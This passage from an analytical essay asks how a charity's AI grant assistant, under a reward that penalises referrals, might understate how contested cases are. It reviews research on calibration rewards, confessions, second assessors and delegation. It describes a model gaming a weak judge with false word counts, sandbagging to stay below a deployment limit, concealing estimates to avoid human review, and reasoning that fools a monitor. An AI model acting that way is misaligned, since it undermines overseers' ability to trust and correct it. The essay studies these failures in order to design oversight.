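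This experiment also involved a conflict between training and a later instruction, and the model could not pass the decision to a human. The charity's assistant faces a milder conflict. Its training favours closing every application, which contradicts its instruction to refer contested cases, but such cases may be rare. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the whole training set opposed the later principles. They say they don't know what would happen if only 5% of it did.

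If the result does carry over, the assistant would log a reason for each payment, for example that need obviously comes first. These reasons could make a check less reliable. A small model that Howe and Carroll used as a monitor sometimes flagged a violation when it was given only the answer, then approved the same answer when it was also given the reasoning. The trustees might therefore do better to judge the choice between the two applicants before reading the assistant's explanation.

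### Predicting how people divide

Ni and colleagues measured something much closer to an estimate of contestedness. They asked models what share of human annotators would apply a label to a text, and compared the answers with the real shares. The labels concerned whether a post was hate speech, whether it expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

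Ni and colleagues compared language models tuned on human preferences with models from DeepSeek's R1 series, which reason at length and whose training relies on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They paired models of the same size that shared a base model, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and tested each pair on five datasets with and without worked examples, for a total of 50 matched comparisons.

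On texts where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the R1 models came closer to the real division in only nine of the 50. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and real shares on these texts when the models saw no worked examples.

| Label | Preference-tuned, answering at once | Preference-tuned, reasoning first | R1 models |
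|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The R1 models were 1.5 to 5.3 points further from the real share than the preference-tuned models that reasoned first. The difference was consistent but not huge, since even the better models were wrong by about 20 points. On four of the five labels, the R1 models did better than the preference-tuned models that answered immediately. Reasoning generally helped the preference-tuned models, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

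The size of a prediction error alone doesn't show whether a model underestimates disagreement. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, predictions of 84% and 36% are both off by 24 points. But the 84% prediction implies a minority of only 16%, when the actual minority was 40%. The 36% prediction gets the majority wrong but implies a minority of 36%, which is nearly right.

Two other results suggest that the R1 models do expect too much agreement. On a random sample of texts, many of which the annotators largely agreed on, the R1 models came closer to the real share in 31 of the 50 comparisons. A model that leaned towards consensus would do well on those texts and badly on the divisive ones, which is the pattern Ni and colleagues found. They also read two of the largest models' reasoning on 40 texts. In 85% of cases the R1 model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone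 would apply them the same way, while the preference-tuned model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. This sample is small, and the texts were chosen because the two models disagreed on them.

It is less clear that training on verifiable answers caused the difference. Four of the five R1 models learned by imitating the outputs of the largest one and did not go through reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. The preference-tuned models came from several developers, whose training could have differed in other ways. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of the same model, one with each kind of training, and keep everything else the same.

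Calibration tests might not reveal the problem, because calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities, and the same reasoning may affect them differently. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that this kind of reasoning helps models judge how confident to be in their own answers. The charity's assistant could therefore pass a calibration test on factual questions and still fail to predict when the trustees would disagree.

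### An explanation that needs no conflict of interest

Nobody penalised the R1 models for referring a question to a human, yet they were worse at predicting strong disagreement and probably expected too little of it. Ni and colleagues suggest that training a model on questions with one right answer may make it worse at recognising that several answers are defensible. A model that learned to treat every question like a mathematics problem would expect people to agree.

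This explanation competes with conflict of interest, because either would lead an assistant to report a 10% chance of rejection when the accurate figure is 40%. It seems at least as plausible on present evidence, since it fits an observed difference between models that predict human opinion. Howe and Carroll's results show that a reward can bias reasoning in the direction it favours, but not that it biases predictions of disagreement.

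The charity would need to know which explanation was right before trying to correct the problem. If the half point was responsible, the developers could raise the score for referring. If training on single-answer questions was responsible, raising the score would make the assistant refer more often but no better at telling which cases to refer. It would need to learn from examples of real disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that small models trained on thousands of human ratings were wrong by 9 to 11 points on the divisive comparisons of chatbot replies, about half the error of the best approach in the table. The texts therefore contain information that a model can use to predict disagreement.

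Both explanations could also be true of the same assistant. For instance, an assistant trained with an answer key that recorded only the majority view would learn to expect one right answer, and would also get a lower score for a referral than for that answer.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Developers could test the explanations by training copies of one model to do the charity's work, changing only the score for a referral. A closed application might earn 1 point for every copy, while a referral earned 0.75 for some copies, 0.5 for others and 0.25 for the rest. The developers would detect and penalise mistakes at the same rate for every copy. They would need to train several copies at each score, because two runs of the same training can produce different results.

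After training, the developers would take the copies out of the task and ask them to predict what share of people would object to each of several decisions. The answers would have no consequences, and the questions wouldn't mention referring. Models ask humans less often when carrying out a task than when judging one, so an estimate made during the task might mix that effect with the effect of training. The developers would then compare the predictions with the views of real people entitled to a say in the decisions.

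Five people would be too few for this. If 40% of a large population would object, the share who object in a random sample of five is typically off by about 22 percentage points, while in a sample of 50 it is off by about 7. Over a few hundred decisions, these errors would largely average out.

The explanations predict different patterns. The figures below are invented and show the average estimate for decisions to which 40% of people object.

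| Explanation | Referral earns 0.75 | Referral earns 0.5 | Referral earns 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost changes only the decision | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The cost distorts the estimate | 38% | 28% | 15% |
| Training on single answers lowers the estimate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Both the cost and single answers lower it | 24% | 17% | 9% |

Referrals should fall from left to right in every row, so counting them would not show which explanation is right. The developers should still count them, because if all the copies referred equally often, the scores did not create a conflict and the estimates could not be used to test the explanations. To measure the effect of single-answer questions separately, they could train more copies only on mathematics problems, with no option to refer, and give them the same prediction test.

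The copies must also receive the same information about the trustees. If copies learn what a trustee thinks only when they refer a case, a copy with a low score for referring would see fewer verdicts, and its estimates could get worse through lack of practice. The low score would have caused those errors, but the estimates might be too high as often as too low. Showing every copy the same verdicts on the same cases would remove this difference.

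A low estimate outside the task could still mean either that the copy had lost the ability to recognise disagreement or that it had learned to give low figures whenever anyone asks. To look for evidence, the developers could train a simple predictor to recover the real level of disagreement from the model's internal activity. If the predictor worked equally well for every copy while the stated estimates fell with the referral score, the information would still be there. Even then, the developers couldn't be sure that the copy was misreporting, because a model can carry information that it never uses to answer.

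## Ways to remove the conflict and what each one leaves

The best reason for calling the conflict a design fault is that the charity's developers chose the half point and could change it, whereas no hospital can change what Medicare pays a urologist. The argument as stated at the start needs all five premises, so it fails if any one of them is made false. Fixed rules take authority away from the agent, and different payoffs change the loss from referring and the weak penalty. A separate reward for accuracy protects the estimate, and a second assessor supplies the missing check.

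### Rules that take the decision away

The trustees could require a referral whenever two eligible applicants compete for the last grant, much as the Stark law bars doctors from a class of referrals in which they have a stake. The rule works best if the assistant doesn't apply it. The payment software can compare the fund's balance with the eligible claims and hold the payment, however contested the assistant thinks the choice is. If the rule instead covers "cases that raise a question of fairness", the assistant has to decide which cases those are, so it regains authority over when to refer.

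AI models followed explicit rules almost perfectly in Pochampally's tests, so the harder task is writing rules that pick out the right cases. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule under which an agent asks the user whenever certain words appear and otherwise acts. The rule, written after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the human annotators on 69.1% of them, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion could be undone. A rule triggered by the words "permanently delete" would stop an agent told to "permanently delete" a disposable cache file but not one told to "remove" someone's thesis.

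A list of cases to refer also misses questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether falling behind on rent to pay for a relative's funeral abroad counts as hardship. The trustees could instead list the cases that the assistant may decide and have it refer everything else. Unfamiliar cases would then reach them, including many that are uncontroversial. The assistant would still have some authority over what to refer, because it could classify the funeral case as ordinary rent arrears and decide it itself.

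### Changing the payoffs

In the charity's main example, the assistant's threshold is 20% instead of 5% because it loses 6 by referring (*k*) and bears only 30% of the loss of 100 from a mistake (*a* = 0.3). If it bore the whole loss, its threshold would fall to 6%. It would still wrongly keep cases between 5% and 6%, but the charity's expected loss on each would be at most 1 more than if the assistant had referred it.

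This doesn't require finding every mistake. The trustees could examine a random tenth of the cases the assistant kept, and the developers could deduct ten times the loss for each mistake found. On average, the assistant would lose as much as if the trustees had examined every case. The trustees would need the original files, though, because the record of the Friday payment looks like any other.

Alternatively, the developers could leave the penalty unchanged and cut *k* from 6 to 1.5, which gives a threshold of 1.5/30, or 5%. That works only if they are right about how much of the loss reaches the assistant.

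| Actual value of *a* | Threshold when *k* = 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | Under-referral |
| 0.3 | 5% | Same threshold as the charity |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | Over-referral |
| 1 | 1.5% | Over-referral |

Developers who worry about under-referral may cut *k* too far. Suppose they cut it to 0.3, which lowers the threshold to 1%, and 90 of 100 applications have a 2% chance of rejection. The assistant refers all 90. This saves the charity 180 in expected mistakes but costs it 450, including 30 hours of trustees' time at 20 minutes a case. Trustees with 90 routine cases to read will probably give less attention to the few contested ones.

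### Paying for an accurate estimate

Suppose the trustees require a referral whenever the assistant estimates more than a 5% chance that they would reject its answer, and the developers separately reward accurate estimates with a quadratic score, also called a Brier score. An assistant that reports *r* loses *w*(1 − *r*)² if the trustees would have rejected its answer and *wr*² if they would have accepted it, where *w* is the weight of the score. If the real chance of rejection is *q*, an honest report of *r* = *q* has the smallest average loss, and any other report adds *w*(*r* − *q*)² to that loss.

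At *q* = 10%, the assistant can avoid a referral with the smallest penalty by reporting 5%, which adds 0.05² × *w*, or 0.0025*w*. As before, concealing a case gains the assistant 6 − 30*q*, which is 3 here, so honesty is better for it only if *w* is above 1,200.

The closer a case is to the 5% line, the more the assistant gains by concealing it and the smaller the lie it needs. At *q* = 6% it gains 4.2 and loses 0.0001*w*, so *w* must exceed 42,000 to keep it honest. Just above 5%, the gain approaches 4.5 and the loss approaches zero, so no finite weight can make the assistant honest about every case.

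| Weight *w* | Cases that the assistant conceals | Most the charity loses on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 20% | 15 |
| 100 | 5% to 16% | 11 |
| 1,200 | 5% to 10% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5% to 7% | 2 |

The remaining lies do little harm because they occur near the line, where the charity barely cares whether the assistant refers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proves a similar result for any expert with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall, and the hall's owner gives the forecaster a small kickback. An ordinary score can't guarantee an honest forecast unless the mayor deducts whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. If she knows the kickback only roughly, a suitable deduction limits the forecaster's gain from lying to no more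 than her uncertainty about its size.

Boutilier also considers keeping the decision rule secret, which reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. The trustees could keep the 5% threshold secret, but an assistant trained on thousands of cases would probably learn roughly what it was.

Unlike the mayor, who has to discover the kickback, the charity's developers already know the assistant's reward because they wrote it. They could refund the 6 after each referral and cancel the penalties on cases the assistant kept. The assistant would then be as indifferent to the referral as Armstrong's agent is to a change of goal, so even a tiny weight would make honesty its best strategy. But it would also lose nothing by making bad decisions, so these changes should apply only to the reward for the estimate.

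In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions and state its confidence, using a reward for accuracy combined with one for calibration. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost the squared difference between its confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other model, so some of the improvement carried over.

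Damani and colleagues prove that their reward gives the model no reason to choose an answer that is less likely to be right. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *p*, it earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which rises with *p*. Doubling the weight on the confidence penalty would remove this guarantee. A best guess with a 25% chance of being right would then average 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, so the model would do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which scores zero.

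On the charity's scale, the weight is safe only up to 30, which is the assistant's share of the loss from a mistake. A weight of 1,200 would encourage the assistant to propose grants it was certain the trustees would reject, because it could predict their verdict perfectly. The developers therefore need to reward the choice of applicant and the estimate separately.

### What could count as the right answer

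*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary accuracy score no longer ensures truthful reports when the decision determines which outcome anyone observes. The trustees face this problem because they learn whether they would have objected only if they see the case, whereas the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony.

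For the charity, such a score could make the conflict worse. Even an honest estimate of 10% loses 0.09*w* on average because the verdict is uncertain, which is 108 at a weight of 1,200. If the developers can score only the cases that trustees see, the assistant avoids this loss by keeping the case, so its own loss from referring rises from 6 to 114.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a fix: choose actions partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. The trustees could review a random 5% of the cases the assistant wanted to keep, and the developers could multiply the scores on those cases by 20. The average loss from scoring would then be the same whether the assistant kept a case or referred it. The fix fails if some cases have no chance of review.

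One trustee's verdict is still a poor measure of disagreement, since in the Friday case it depends on who is on duty. The developers could instead ask a panel and score the assistant's estimate against the share who object. With 50 people, the average loss from an honest estimate of 10% falls from 108 to about 2, so the assistant has much less reason to avoid uncertain cases. Ni and colleagues trained small models with this kind of score, using the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of annotators.

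They also found that developers get better estimates by asking a model what share of people would apply a label than by asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On divisive texts, the direct question gave the more accurate result in 98% of comparisons. If a model gives the majority answer every time, counting its answers won't show that a large minority disagrees, even though the model may be able to estimate the size of that minority.

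Language models are likely to be poor substitutes for human panels on the cases that matter most, though developers may be tempted to use them because panels are expensive. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that, on detailed real-world dilemmas, models matched human judgements where people largely agreed but missed the range of views where they didn't. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on which patient should receive a kidney, a choice much like the charity's, and found that they tended to settle on one recommendation even when people persistently disagreed. A simulated panel could therefore train the assistant to treat contested questions as settled.

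A real panel has limits too, because paid annotators aren't the charity's trustees, and the share of strangers who would object may differ from the share of people entitled to decide. Counting verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often matched the majority verdict while giving different weight to considerations such as harm, promises and what someone deserves. All five trustees might likewise vote for a family with a sick child, some because of the illness and others because the family applied first, and then disagree about the next case.

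### Rewarding honesty apart from the task

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model's answer separately from its honesty about that answer. After the model answers, developers ask it for a confession, which states which instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed them and any difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

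OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher.

One experiment used the same weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The model being trained had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and it learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

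*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that confessing is easier than lying well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward. A false confession might succeed half the time, but a model that shows exactly how it tricked the tests can convince the judge more often, so an honest confession earns more reward.

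This is encouraging for the design view, because the judge was equally easy to fool in both cases and only the reward differed. The charity could apply the idea by having the assistant propose a payment and then estimate, for a separate reward, how likely the trustees were to object. Software would hold the payment if the estimate was above 5%. Confessions normally come after the action, but this one would have to come before the money left the account. Holding a payment could lower the reward for the proposal, but the conflict would return if it lowered the reward for the estimate.

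However, confessions don't correct a sincere mistake. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't realised it had done anything wrong. An assistant that put the chance of rejection at 40% and paid anyway could admit it, but one whose training had lowered its estimate to 10% would have nothing to confess. The method also doesn't need verified labels, so developers can use it in any kind of training, but the judge therefore has no measured disagreement to check the 10% against.

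Confessions can also leave out the motive. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failures they inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it was trying to stay below the limit. The charity's assistant might similarly admit that it hadn't asked a trustee without saying why.

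The separate reward is probably essential. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that a model was prompted to write alongside its answer, with no training to make the report honest. The report mirrored the answer. Without the separate reward, the assistant might therefore just repeat its case for paying the family when asked to log how contested the decision is.

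### A second assessor

Someone other than the AI could judge how contested each case is. A human assessor gets no points for closing applications, though trustees who dislike interruptions may prefer to find that few cases needed their attention. Human assessors also disagree with each other. When Pochampally compared each annotator with the other two, they agreed on only 74% to 80% of scenarios.

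A second model could read every case, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose each misses 40% of contested cases. If their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both, but if they miss the same cases, 40% still get through.

Shared training makes the worse result more likely. Every model Pochampally tested, regardless of company, acted in at least a fifth of the scenarios where the annotators would have held back. Switching to another company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an assessor without the bias, though these rates don't show whether the models failed on the same scenarios. Models that learned mainly from questions with one verifiable answer would be a poor choice of assessor because they seem to expect too much agreement.

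The assessor can also be part of the system it assesses. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest "personality" in a small set of extra parameters, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training the personality therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas training a model to confess adjusts the same parameters that produce its answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in shared parameters, because a confessing model can use whatever it computed while answering.

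That access helps to expose an assistant that hides an accurate estimate, but it helps less if the half point has distorted the estimate, because an assessor built on the assistant's parameters may have the same distortion. A separately trained model lacks that access, but the half point hasn't shaped it. The trustees could use both and look at the cases where they differ.

Even an unrelated assessor can be biased if it shares the assistant's incentives. If it learns from past complaints, it will consider the Friday payment uncontroversial, because the pensioner never complained. If its developers reward it for reducing the trustees' workload, it has its own reason not to flag cases. The assessor should also read both applicants' files, since the assistant's summary could omit the pensioner.

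### When a biased judge is good enough

The trustees may do better to accept some bias than to remove it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a principal should delegate to an agent that has different values but may be better informed. They prove that delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment, but delegating a particular kind of decision may not. For decisions both would face, their test for delegating is whether the agent's mistakes would cause a lower expected loss than the principal's.

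In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she always does, and her mistakes reduce her average result by 1.67. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box, but his preferences make him too eager half the time and too cautious the other half. His mistakes would reduce her average result by 1.75, so she should decide for herself. If his bias towards caution were less than half as strong, his mistakes would reduce it by only 1.5, and she should let him decide.

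An agent may also be worth using because it can do things the principal can't. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from the same three plus two better ones. They choose equally well, but the average payoff is 0.67 with her boxes and 1.9 with his, so she could pay him a modest fee to choose for her and still gain. The charity's assistant has a similar advantage if it can process applications that the trustees would never have time to read.

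Another of their examples is less convincing. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and they conclude that Alice should pay a risk-averse Bob $50 to rule out one wrong value and decide for her whether to open it. But opening the box is worthwhile for her only when he has ruled out the −$400. That happens a quarter of the time and leaves an average of about $117, so his information is worth only about $29 to her, even if he decides exactly as she would want.

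The same kind of comparison can favour the charity's assistant. Suppose 90 out of 100 applications each have a 1% chance of rejection, five have a 15% chance and five have a 40% chance.

| Who decides what to refer | Cases referred | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge with accurate estimates | 10 | 140 |
| Assistant with a 20% threshold | 5 | 190 |
| Impartial clerk who can't tell the cases apart | 0 | 365 |
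| Nobody (the trustees read everything) | 100 | 500 |

The clerk refers nothing because the average chance of rejection is 3.65%, below the charity's threshold. The biased assistant does much better because it recognises the most contested cases. But if its reward reflected only a tenth of the loss from mistakes, its threshold would be 60%, and it would do no better than the clerk.

Herrmann and colleagues criticise earlier economic models for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI. They average over the possible biases instead. If the trustees think thresholds of 20% and 60% are equally likely, they should expect a loss of about 278 and still prefer the assistant to the clerk. This calculation is only as good as the trustees' list of possibilities, and an assistant whose estimates are distorted might refer the wrong cases altogether.

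The framework also assumes that the principal has a single set of values, but the charity's trustees sometimes disagree. On the Friday grant, three of the five trustees want the family to have the money, so they lose nothing if the assistant pays without asking. These three could reasonably accept its bias, while the two who would have objected bear the loss. A vote to tolerate the bias could therefore pass because the assistant usually sides with the majority.
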